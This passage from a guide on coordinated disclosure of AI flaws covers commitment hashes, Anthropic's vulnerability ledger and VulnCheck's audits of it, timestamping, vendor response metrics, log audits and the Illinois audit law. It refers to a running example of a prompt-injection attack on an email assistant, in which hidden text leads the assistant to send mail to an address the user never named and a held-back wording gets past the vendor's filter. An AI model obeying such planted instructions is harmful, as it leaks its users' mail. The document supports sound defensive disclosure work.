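The public version still gives the result for the reworded email. Attackers can learn from it that rewording helps, but most would try that anyway. Without that figure, customers might believe that 2 in 50 was the worst rate in the retest, when the reworded email worked more than twice as often. The version number and settings are also missing, but only to save space. They reveal almost nothing, and the researcher could add them for readers who want to compare the result with their own tests.

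### Where to put the public version

A summary on the researcher's own website may be hard to find and may disappear. Two public databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), accept reports about any company's AI system. Both take vulnerabilities and hazards, and AIID also takes incidents, according to the comparison by Longpre and colleagues.

The email assistant's flaw could therefore go into either database as long as nobody has lost any mail. If a stranger then stole the law firm's contracts, the theft would belong in AIID, with a link to the earlier entry. The health chatbot's dosing error could likewise go into either database as a hazard, and would belong in AIID once a patient had been harmed. This makes the databases useful for recording findings that fall outside the CVE definition.

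Both provide for public disclosure, so the researcher should send them only the public version. Longpre and colleagues found that neither coordinates reports with other organisations, which means she has to warn the affected vendors herself before submitting anything. Of the two, only AIID lets a reporter stay anonymous.

Their forms are short, with six required fields for AVID and seven for AIID. If a form has no field for the number of runs or for each party's status, she should put these in the description, along with the case number and the date of the next review.

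## Proving a secret record existed without revealing it

The public summary of the email assistant's flaw leaves out the attack text. While the text is private, the researcher can publish a commitment hash, which is a short fingerprint of the document. If she publishes the text a year later, readers can use the hash to check that it is the one she tested in March 2026, rather than having to trust her.

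### Making and checking a hash

A hash function is a public calculation that turns any file into a string of fixed length. SHA-3-512, for example, turns the letters "abc" into the same 128 characters, beginning b751850b1a57, on every computer. Changing one letter gives a completely different string.

Nobody knows a practical way to recover a file from its hash, except by guessing files and hashing each one. Finding two files with the same hash is also impractical (about 2²⁵⁶ attempts for SHA3-512), so once the researcher has published a hash, she cannot swap the document for another.

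She would proceed as follows:

1. She writes the document in a fixed format. "4 March 2026" and "2026-03-04" mean the same thing but give different hashes, and so does an extra space.
2. She adds a long random value, which her computer generates, as one of the fields.
3. She hashes the finished file and stores the exact file safely.
4. She publishes the hash.
5. When secrecy is no longer necessary, she publishes the file, including the random value. Anyone can hash it and compare the result with the string she published earlier.

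If a word processor has since changed the file's quotation marks, the check will fail even though she is honest. She should keep a backup and never open the original in a program that might resave it.

### Why the random value matters

If the hashed record were a single line giving only the vendor, the date and the type of flaw, an attacker could try every possible line. With 264 vendors (the number of AI companies in Piao and colleagues' study), 365 dates and 20 types of flaw, there are 264 × 365 × 20 = 1,927,200 possibilities, which an ordinary laptop can hash within seconds. The attacker would learn from the matching line which vendor's product has an unrepaired flaw and what type of flaw it is.

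A random 128-bit value prevents this. The attacker would have to try all 2¹²⁸ possible values, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, for each of the 1,927,200 lines. At a trillion guesses a second, a single line would take about 10¹⁹ years. The value has to come from a proper random generator, because an attacker could guess a birthday or a favourite phrase.

A long description is also hard to guess, since the attacker would have to get every word and comma right. But a researcher may not notice that a record is short or made up mostly of standard phrases, so adding the random value every time is safer.

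### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes commitment hashes for vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's software. This ledger covers ordinary bugs in code, but it is a precedent for recording AI flaws in the same way.

When Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the model had found were still unpatched. They published hashes of some of the reports and exploits they were keeping secret, and promised to reveal each document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability. Outsiders did not know when Anthropic had sent each report, so they could not tell when a document was overdue for release.

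Anthropic launched a public ledger on 22 May. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains the rules. Each entry is a SHA-3-512 hash of one document, whose fields include:

- the finding's identifier, title and type;
- the software project, the version of the code and the location of the bug;
- the times at which Anthropic discovered the bug and created the record;
- severity ratings from Claude and from an outside security firm;
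- a description, the technical details and the steps to reproduce the bug;
- a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the bug.

If Anthropic does not know a value when it computes the hash, it records the field as "null". The fields must appear in alphabetical order with no spaces between them.

The public sees more of each entry over time.

| Stage | What the ledger shows |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The hash and the commitment date |
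| After it sends them the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the discovery date |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, the project and the type of bug, with a link to the hashed document |

Anthropic's entry *ANT-2026-ZQ8AY22X · craftcms/cms* has reached the last stage. It describes a flaw in Craft CMS, a program for running websites, that let someone with a preview link log in as an administrator. The hashed document has 15 fields, six of them null, and no separate random value. The lack of a random value is not a serious weakness here because the document's two paragraphs of technical prose would be almost impossible to guess, but a shorter record might be easier to guess.

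Anthropic never removes a hash. If it edits a finding's details, the new version gets a new hash and entry, and the old entry stays in the ledger as "withdrawn". If findings describe the same bug, it marks them as duplicates. If it published a wrong patch date, it keeps the date on the finding's timeline and labels it a correction. Anthropic treats mistakes much as the researcher does in her event log.

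The rules are weaker for entries that Anthropic withdraws before revealing them. Those entries show only the hash and the commitment date, so an outsider cannot tell whether Anthropic reworded a description or discovered that the bug was not real. Adding a short reason, such as "edited" or "not a bug", would distinguish the two cases without giving an attacker anything useful.

### How the figures have changed

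The first set of totals below comes from Anthropic's (2026) accompanying dashboard on the day the ledger opened, and the second comes from Anthropic (2026) on 2 November. The May count of ledger entries comes from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, an email that Oracle engineer Coopersmith (2026) sent to a public mailing list.

| | 22–23 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
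| Entries in the ledger | 1,611 | 7,349 |
| Findings reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 (91% of those reported) | 3,635 (71%) |
| Patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |

Anthropic calls the reported findings "disclosed", but as Coopersmith pointed out, this means that it has told the maintainers, not the public.

Outside firms had checked 1,862 of the 5,087 reported findings. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly to maintainers and warns that they may include false positives. These totals leave out most of the 37,966 possible vulnerabilities that the models had suggested by November. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of those.

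### VulnCheck's audit

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has compared the ledger with Anthropic's claims several times. In June, he counted ten findings that were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline but still secret (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). He could do this without knowing what the bugs were, which is a large part of the case for having a ledger.

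Garrity's September audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), was more critical. He reported that the dashboard listed 421 findings as patched, while the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. The lists of public advisories also differed, with 70 CVE entries on one page and 82 on another.

Innocent explanations are possible. Anthropic may count a patch on the dashboard as soon as it finds one, but mark the ledger entry as fixed only when it reveals the finding. At the time, it generally waited 45 days after a patch before publishing the full details. It also withholds a CVE number until the disclosure window has closed and the issuing authority has published the record. Some maintainers fix bugs without publishing an advisory. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company then has to search for the patch with Claude, so it probably undercounts patches.

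The 45-day wait does not explain why so few entries became "fixed" after the August update. That update came on the 26th, so any patch Anthropic knew about then would have passed the 45-day mark by 10 October. If the wait were the whole explanation, about 200 more entries should have become "fixed" by November. Only 15 did, according to Garrity's follow-up in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Meanwhile, the dashboard's total had risen to 629, compared with 217 in the ledger. Anthropic may have kept many findings secret for longer or simply not updated their status. Its notes on the changes do not explain the gap.

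Garrity also found that the ledger's "publicly revealed" dates were misleading. By September, Anthropic had updated the ledger only twice, each time in bulk, so an entry's date might not be the day the public could first read it. A reader who used that date to check whether Anthropic met a deadline could reach the wrong answer.

His third criticism was about severity. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic attributes such differences to rules specific to each project, which Claude does not have when it rates a bug. The outside firms gave the same rating as Claude for 88.0% of 1,868 findings, although they kept the "critical" rating for only 170 of the 302 that Claude had rated critical. The firms work for Anthropic, while maintainers know how people use their software but may prefer not to call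 their own bugs serious. The two comparisons also cover different sets of findings, so they do not settle who is right.

The hash is useful in this dispute because the document contains Claude's original rating. If Anthropic later lowered that rating to make Claude look more accurate, the check would fail. If an outside firm revises its own rating, Anthropic shows the new one next to the original.

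VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, and the September article ends with an advertisement for its products. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful with Garrity's interpretations, but anyone can repeat his counts from the public ledger. His weakest argument is that the number of withdrawn and duplicate entries casts doubt on Anthropic's claim that over 90% of reviewed findings are real. A duplicate can still be a real bug, and Anthropic may withdraw an entry only because it reworded the description.

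Anthropic has since updated the ledger, on 2 October and 2 November, and the dates are now in UTC. In November the company also lowered three of its totals because many reported findings had turned out to be duplicates. In June, Garrity had complained that the ledger was missing CVE-2026-4747, a bug in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised. The bug now appears in the dashboard's list of CVE entries.

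### What a hash cannot prove

A matching hash does not show that the document is true. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". Readers can rule out an empty file, because it always has the same hash, but not a page of nonsense. In June, more than two weeks after the ledger opened, Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking for trust. He wanted to know what the bugs were, which hashes do not reveal.

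Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by 6 November. He found that 19 were not vulnerabilities, according to Infosecurity Magazine. A hash of any of those 19 reports would still match, so evidence that a finding is real has to come from someone who tests it, or from a maintainer who repairs it, as happened with Craft CMS.

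Hashes also do not show whether the owner left anything out. A vendor could publish hashes for the reports it handled well and none for the rest. It could also hash two opposite statements, "we will fix this in May" and "we will not fix this in May", and reveal only the one that came true. Anthropic's rule against removing hashes helps with the second trick, because the unopened hash stays visible. But an honest ledger can also have many unopened hashes. In November, 1,654 entries were duplicates and 419 were withdrawn, together 28% of the ledger. Those that Anthropic marked as such before revealing them may never be opened.

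The third problem is that a hash does not reliably show when someone computed it. According to Anthropic's timeline for the Craft CMS case, it sent the report on 18 February, and the maintainers released a patch the same day. Anthropic gives 8 May, 79 days later, as the commitment date and 20 May as the reveal date. The ledger opened on 22 May. Unless Anthropic had published this hash somewhere else, outsiders could not have seen it before the supposed reveal, so it could not show them that Anthropic had the finding earlier.

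Anthropic has become more careful about what it says its ledger can prove. In May it claimed that the ledger could prove a finding's "existence and commitment date". *Disclosure ledger* also said that the company published each hash "immediately as proof of possession". The November text says only that readers can check later details against the hashes. It adds that the commitment date comes from Anthropic's own records and may be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash.

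### Getting an independent date

A timestamping service can supply the missing date. The researcher sends it the hash, and the service returns a signed statement that it received this hash at, say, 14:05 UTC on 4 March 2026. Anyone can check the signature with the service's public key. The service never receives the document, so it cannot leak it.

The statement proves that the document existed by that time, but the document could be older. If Example Mail learned of a flaw in January and had its record stamped in March, the stamp would not reveal the delay. A dishonest or hacked service could also sign a false date, so she could use two independent services.

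In September, Garrity counted 18 revealed findings in Anthropic's ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Claude may have found these bugs independently, or it may have seen the fixes first. If an outside service had timestamped the hashes before the patches came out, readers would know that Anthropic had the findings first.

A cheaper method is for the researcher to give the hash to people who have no reason to help her cheat. She can include it in her report to the vendor, Example Mail, and in her email to CERT/CC, so that each has a copy with its own date of receipt. The vendor is a particularly good witness because it would be the first to object if she later backdated her work.

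Public mailing lists can serve the same purpose. Coopersmith's email is independent evidence of roughly how many entries Anthropic's ledger had on 23 May, although it does not include the hashes. With each update, Anthropic now publishes a checksum, a single hash of the dashboard's underlying data. If that data includes the ledger, anyone could post the checksum to a dated public list, and that one line would show that all 7,349 entries existed by then.

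### Logs that nobody can quietly rewrite

A stamp protects one document, but records such as the researcher's event log keep growing. She can link the entries by including in each one the hash of the entry before it. Each entry then depends on all the earlier ones, so if she changed entry 4, its hash and every later one would change.

She could still rewrite the whole log and recompute all the hashes, so she adds the latest hash to each email she sends to Example Mail. If she later alters an old entry, her log will no longer match the hashes in the vendor's inbox.

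An append-only log applies the same idea to many records. The operator hashes each record, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, called the root, remains. To prove that one record is in a log of 7,349, the operator supplies at most 13 other hashes, because each round of pairing halves the number of hashes and 2¹³ is 8,192. The person checking does not need to see any other record. A similar short proof shows that today's log contains everything in yesterday's, in the same order. Browser makers already rely on such logs to catch fraudulent website certificates.

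An operator could still show one version of the log to the public and another to a regulator, so independent observers need to save the roots and compare them. They can do something similar with Anthropic's ledger by keeping a copy of each update and checking that every old hash is still there. This takes more storage but requires only a simple program.

### Proving that an attack works without showing it

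A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a hash by letting someone prove that a statement about a secret is true without revealing the secret. For a software bug, the statement might be "I know an input that makes this exact version of the program write outside its memory." The researcher runs the program on the secret input inside special software, which produces a proof that anyone, including the vendor, can check without learning the input.

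A zero-knowledge proof that a program has a bug would answer the objection that a hashed document may be nonsense. But producing the proof takes far more computing power than running the program, and the proof covers only the statement as written. A proof that a program writes outside its memory, for example, does not show that the bug is dangerous or that people use the program in a way that exposes it.

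The method is currently a poor fit for most AI flaws. The researcher cannot run Example Mail's model inside the proof software because she doesn't have the model. The vendor could, but a large model would need enormous computing power, and the vendor has little reason to pay for a proof against itself. The statement to be proved can also be hard to write. Software can easily test "The assistant sent a message to an address that the user never mentioned", but a person or another model would have to judge "The assistant gave dangerous medical advice". In such cases, it is simpler to let a trusted reviewer read the private file.

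### Using hashes for AI flaws

Commitment hashes need only small changes to work for AI flaws, mainly hashing the case file in parts. Anthropic hashes each software finding as a single document because it expects to publish the whole document eventually. But the email assistant's hidden text may never be safe to publish, and if one hash covered the whole case file, withholding that text would prevent the public from checking any of the file.

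The researcher can instead make four documents, each with its own random value.

| Document | When she reveals it |
|---|---|
| Vendor, product and dates | When the terms allow it |
| Settings and test counts | In the public summary |
| The four wordings she held back for the retest | To Example Mail only, after the retest |
| Attack text and transcripts | When the attack no longer works, or never |

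A researcher with four secret documents can hash each one with its own random value, then hash the four results together to get one string to publish or have timestamped. When she reveals the first document and its random value, she also supplies the other three hashes so that readers can recompute the published string. Each document needs its own random value because, without one, an attacker could take the hash of a document that contained little more than "high severity" and guess its contents in a few tries.

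The third document could settle an argument likely to arise with AI flaws. After Example Mail added its filter, one of the held-back wordings still worked in 5 of 50 runs. The company might suspect that the researcher wrote it after 15 June to get around the filter. If she had included the hash in her report of 4 March, Example Mail could check that the wording was older than the filter. She would reveal the wording only to the company, so attackers would not learn it.

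She can commit to her test plan in the same way. A stamped note from the morning of 3 March that reads "50 runs, default settings, success means that the second account receives the lunch order" would show that she did not choose the number of runs after seeing the results. It would not show that she ran the test only once, because she could have stamped several plans and revealed only the one with the most impressive result. The vendor should therefore also check its own logs for other tests from her account.

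A timestamped hash of the transcripts proves that they existed by a certain date, but a person could have written them instead of the model, so the session identifiers are still important. The vendor should also give the researcher a timestamped hash of its own copy. If the two sides later present different transcripts, an independent reviewer can see which version is older.

Vendors could also use hashes to identify model versions. Each time Example Mail changed the model, its hidden instructions or its filters, it could hash the complete set and show the first few characters on the settings page. The researcher could then write down those characters instead of "exact build unknown". She could not check the hash without the model's weights, and it would not prove that this version had answered her. But she could see that something had changed between 3 March and 17 June, and a reviewer with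 access to the vendor's files could find out what.

A vendor that publishes a ledger of incoming reports should give each reporter a signed receipt containing the hash of their report. Reporters could then look for their own entries, and if one were missing, the receipt would prove that the vendor had left it out. This is the most practical way to test whether a ledger is complete, but it depends on reporters checking and does not cover flaws that the vendor's own staff discovered.

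Publishing a hash may break the terms of a bounty programme. The hash alone reveals nothing about the flaw, but a label such as "Example Mail, prompt injection" reveals what the random value was meant to hide. Anthropic's public bounty rules forbid reporters from revealing even that a vulnerability exists, which a labelled hash would do. A private timestamp is safer because only the timestamping service sees the hash, and the researcher does not have to tell the service which company is involved. If she has signed a non-disclosure agreement, she should ask whether it permits a private timestamp.

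When she destroys the attack text in June 2028, she should also destroy its random value. Otherwise, someone who had part of the text could use the hash to test guesses about the rest. The hash can stay in the event log. The other three documents can still be checked, so a reader in 2030 could confirm the dates and the count of 14 in 50.

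## Using the records to judge vendors, reporters and coordinators

Readers who can check the dates in a case file can use them to judge the people involved. A company choosing an email assistant may want to know which vendor repairs flaws fastest, and a researcher with a new finding may want a coordinator who gets through to vendors. One file is enough to judge a single case, but comparing vendors requires many files that use the same definitions.

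### What to ask about each party

| Party | Question | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Did a person reply? | Sent, acknowledged, copy of the reply |
| Vendor | Did it repair the flaw? | Mitigated, retested, counts before and after, each party's status |
| Vendor | Did it tell users? | Date and text of its own notice, and who received it |
| Vendor | Did it have a good reason to refuse? | Status, stated reason, scope rules in force that day |
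| Reporter | Did she allow the promised time? | Sent, agreed deadline, any extension, published |
| Reporter | Could the vendor check her report? | Version, steps, counts, the date she supplied anything missing |
| Coordinator | Did it reach everyone affected? | Model supplier, other systems affected, each vendor contacted, the date and address used |
| Coordinator | Did it act quickly? | Escalated, date of each message to a vendor |

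An empty field means "unknown", not "no". The email assistant's log has no entry for a notice from Example Mail to its customers, but the company may have sent one that the researcher never saw. She should ask the company and log the answer.

The researcher reported the flaw on 4 March and published her summary on 1 July, 119 days later. If she had promised to wait 90 days, she kept her promise. A reporter who publishes early has not necessarily broken a promise, because the vendor may have agreed or attackers may already have been using the flaw. The log should therefore include the reason for publishing early as well as the date.

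If a vendor says it could not reproduce a flaw, its log should show how many times it tried, because a few failed attempts are weak evidence against the reporter.

Coordinators are harder to judge, because nobody has a complete list of the affected vendors. Suppose a coordinator warned eight vendors about the hidden-text flaw, and later tests found it in ten vendors' products, including seven of those eight. The coordinator could claim to have reached all eight vendors on its list, but it reached only seven of the ten that needed the warning. It failed the other three only if it could have known they were affected. If they bought their model from the same supplier as Example Mail, the coordinator should probably have found them. The coordinator also has to keep a record of which vendors it warned, or readers have to guess, as with Whisper Leak.

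### Measuring a vendor's speed

Three measures cover most of what people want to know about speed. Time to acknowledge is the number of days from "sent" to the first reply from a person. Time to mitigate runs from "sent" to the day the change reached all users. The share resolved by the deadline needs a formula, because people often choose the wrong denominator:

share resolved by day D = reports mitigated or fixed within D days of "sent" ÷ all reports sent at least D days ago

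The bottom of the fraction includes reports that the vendor declined, disputed or never answered.

Example Mail took two days to acknowledge the researcher's report and 103 days to mitigate the flaw. A 90-day deadline would have expired on 2 June, so this report counts as unresolved by the deadline even though the vendor acted later. The case has no time-to-fix figure because the attack still worked in 2 of 50 runs after the mitigation.

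The share of reports that get a reply is usually the most informative of the three measures. Unanswered reports have no reply time, so they are left out of the average. A vendor that replies to one report in ten, always within an hour, could truthfully advertise an average reply time of under an hour.

### Twenty reports followed for 90 days

The same problem affects repair times. Suppose a vendor receives 20 reports, and an outside observer follows each one for 90 days. The vendor fixes eight flaws, after 10, 14, 20, 21, 25, 30, 35 and 45 days. The other 12 are still open on day 90.

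| Figure | Result | Reports it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to fix, closed cases | 25 days | 8 |
| Median time to fix, closed cases | 23 days | 8 |
| Share fixed within 90 days | 40% | 20 |
| Median time to fix, all cases | More than 90 days | 20 |

On this record, a person who sends this vendor a report has a 60% chance of waiting more than 90 days for a repair. The vendor could still announce that "we fix flaws in 25 days on average", and its arithmetic would be correct, because the eight repair times add up to 200 days. The median for all 20 can't be calculated yet, because it lies between the tenth and eleventh fastest repairs and the vendor has made only eight.

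The mean also gets worse when the vendor clears old cases. If the vendor had fixed a ninth flaw on day 88, the mean would have risen from 25 days to 32, although one more flaw would be gone. The share would have correctly risen from 40% to 45%.

With only twenty reports, the range around the 40% is wide, about 22% to 61% by Wilson's formula, which the researcher also used for her test runs. A competitor that fixed 11 of 20 might be no better.

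Some reports are always too recent to have had their 90 days. Leaving them out is simple and fair, but it wastes information. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use for patients still alive when a study ends, can include them. Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012) applied it to software patches in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, using data from two US government sources and vendors' websites.

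For example, six of the 12 open reports might have arrived only 28 days before the count. The vendor fixed five flaws in the first 28 days, so 15 of the 20 (75%) were still open at that point. The method then leaves out the six recent reports, because nobody knows yet what will happen to them. Of the remaining nine, the vendor fixed three and left six (67%) open. Multiplying 75% by 67% gives an estimate that 50% of such reports are still open after 90 days, compared with 60% from a simple count. This assumes that the vendor will treat the recent reports like the older ones, which may be wrong if, say, the recent ones are mostly jailbreaks.

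### How honest figures can mislead

A vendor can improve its figures without fixing anything. If the vendor in the example closes eight of its 12 open reports as out of scope and stops counting them, its fix rate rises from 40% (8 of 20) to 67% (8 of 12). Some of those closures may be justified, so the remedy is to publish the number of closures and the main reasons for them, not to forbid them. The counts fit in one line, such as "20 reports: 8 fixed, 8 declined as out of scope, 4 open".

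Duplicate reports can make a vendor look better or worse than it is. If four more people report the flaw that took ten days to fix, and the vendor counts each report separately, it appears to have fixed 12 of 24 flaws (50%) in an average of 20 days. Four more reports of an open flaw would instead lower the share fixed. Repair times should count each flaw once, from the earliest report. Time to acknowledge should still count every report, because each reporter is waiting for an answer.

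Late start dates are harder to notice. Suppose Example Mail's engineers took over the case on 18 March and the company counts from then. Its 103 days become 89, and it appears to have met a deadline it missed. This needn't be dishonest, as many ticketing systems start counting when somebody opens a ticket. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report, as Longpre and colleagues point out, so a report can easily spend two weeks in the wrong inbox, and those weeks should still count.

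Comparisons are most unfair between vendors that accept different kinds of report. Suppose two vendors each receive 20 reports of ordinary security bugs and fix 16 by the deadline. One of them also accepts 30 jailbreak reports and fixes nine by the deadline. Its overall share is 50% (25 of 50) and the other vendor's is 80%, although it did equally well on the bugs and fixed nine flaws that the other would not have accepted. Comparing the vendors within each category solves this. In the study by Piao and colleagues, 46 of the 264 vendors say clearly which AI reports they accept, and these are typically the companies that build models. Ranking vendors by overall share would probably put them at a disadvantage, while vendors with no disclosure channel would have no late cases.

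### Auditing a log that the public cannot read

Anyone with the full log can see the errors described so far. But an auditor who picks entries from the vendor's log can't find missing reports, because the vendor never entered them. Comparing a vendor's published figures with one another, as VulnCheck did with Anthropic's, can't reveal them either. To find them, the auditor has to start from copies that someone else holds.

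An audit of Example Mail could go like this:

1. The auditor collects a list of reports from coordinators, bounty platforms and individual reporters. It needs only the case number, the date and proof of sending.
2. Example Mail gives the auditor a hash of its complete log, so that it cannot add entries later without the auditor noticing.
3. The auditor picks 60 reports from the list at random and only then tells Example Mail which ones.
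4. The auditor looks for each report in the log. If one is missing, the auditor searches the support queue and every address where the reporter might have sent it.
5. Example Mail can explain the gaps before the auditor writes anything down as missing.

If 5% of the reports on a long list are missing from the log, each report the auditor picks has a 95% chance of being in the log. The chance that all 60 are there is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing report. If the list has only 200 reports, the chance of finding one rises to about 97%.

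A clean result does not prove that the log is complete. A log that lacks 1% of reports would pass this test more than half the time, and the auditor would need a sample of about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding a missing report. If three of the 60 are missing, the best estimate is that the log lacks 5% of reports, with a range of about 2% to 14%.

These figures also apply only to the list. People with a grievance may be more likely to answer a public call for reports, which would make the vendor look worse, while people bound by non-disclosure agreements may stay away, which could make it look better. Using a coordinator's complete list avoids the first problem. To address the second, Example Mail should tell participants in writing that they may speak to the auditor, and the auditor should report whether it was willing to do so.

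The auditor can still draw a second sample from the vendor's log to check whether its entries are accurate. The auditor can compare the log's dates with those in the reporters' letters, read the reasons for closing reports as out of scope, and ask reporters for the latest test counts on a few flaws marked "fixed".

Little of this work requires the attack text. The auditor can match most reports by case number and date, or by comparing hashes of the reporter's and vendor's copies. Where the text matters, as in a dispute over whether two reports describe the same flaw, the auditor can read it at the vendor's office without taking a copy. The published result needs to include only the size of the list, the sample, the number missing and the method.

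### What Illinois will audit from 2028

Illinois will require yearly audits of the largest AI developers, though not audits of this kind. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The law defines a large frontier developer essentially as California does.

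Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). But WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes a single audit in New York when a developer becomes large enough. Either way, Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires an annual audit.

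Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has complied with Section 10. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, to publish a transparency report with each new model, and not to make materially false statements about its risks or compliance. The audit's stated scope does not include the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, which is in Section 15. The act does not mention flaw reports from outside researchers.

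An auditor may still see some of these records. Each framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must do what its framework describes. If a developer promises in its framework that staff will log every jailbreak report and answer it within three business days, the auditor has to check whether they do. The auditor has less to check if the developer promises less. Each transparency report must also include a way for people to contact the developer, but the act doesn't require anyone to answer.

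Oddly, the act holds a possible federal replacement to a stricter standard. Illinois may let developers follow a federal rule instead of the state's only if the federal rule requires audits of both incident reporting and risk assessments.

The confidentiality terms would suit an audit of case files. The auditor gets everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer may insist that the auditor read them on its premises, and may restrict notes and copies. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor's report must cover the method, any material deviations and any conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report, with its reasons for the redactions. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier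 model and for five years afterwards.

If someone challenges a finding a year later, the restrictions on notes could leave the auditor with little evidence to defend it. Sealed notes kept at the developer's office would protect the secrets just as well. State officials normally receive the redacted report, so they may know little more than the public about what the auditor saw.

TechNet, a technology industry group, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations", WTOP News reported. This is a fair criticism of the main test, which is whether a developer has "substantially complied" with a framework it wrote itself. It is much weaker against a check on dates, because auditors who may disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate should still agree on how long a reply took.

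Congress could still block the audits. A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors proposed on 19 November to let more protective state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but had not released the full text by the end of that month. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that also calls for external audits, but the accord is voluntary and nonbinding, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

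### Whether disclosure speeds up repairs

Publishing records takes effort and carries some risk, but there is evidence that it makes vendors of ordinary software act faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a vulnerability was public, its vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. An earlier version, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2006), put the increase at 137% and estimated that instant disclosure brought patches forward by almost 29 days. The researchers used records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that published vulnerabilities.

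They also found that vendors patched severe vulnerabilities faster, and that open-source projects were quicker than closed-source companies. Vendors were slower to patch vulnerabilities that CERT/CC had not handled. The 2006 paper suggests that CERT/CC had better lines of communication with vendors and that vendors valued its analysis. The slower patching is one of the few pieces of evidence that a coordinator makes a difference, though CERT/CC may also have taken on cases that vendors would have fixed quickly anyway.

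The same caution applies to the main result, because the published vulnerabilities were not chosen at random and may have differed from the secret ones in ways the data did not capture. The work is also about 20 years old. Most importantly for AI flaws, it concerns publishing the vulnerability itself. Some of the pressure on a vendor presumably comes from the fear that attackers will use the published details, and an entry with only dates and a status creates much less of that fear. Such an entry might still embarrass a slow vendor into acting, but these figures do not show that it would.

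The effect of disclosure on attackers matters as well as the speed of repair. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2004) examined how disclosure affects both attackers and vendors in *Impact of Vulnerability Disclosure and Patch Availability*. Users could be worse off with a patch that arrives 29 days sooner if attackers learn about the bug before the patch is available.

Comparable evidence for AI flaws is hard to find. Piao and colleagues describe an earlier case in which researchers told the makers of several commercial language systems that invisible characters in a text could disrupt those systems. The researchers got little response, and most makers did not fix the flaw at the time. Private reporting failed in this case, but without a comparison nobody can tell whether publication would have worked better.

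The records described here could provide that comparison. A coordinator could randomly choose which incoming AI reports get a public entry after a week, listing the vendor, date and status. It would keep the other reports private until the usual time, then compare the share of each group mitigated within 90 days. If the true shares were 60% with an entry and 40% without, the coordinator would need about 97 reports in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A vendor with reports in both groups might speed up on all of them, which would hide part of the effect. Assigning each vendor's reports to a single group would avoid this but require more reports.
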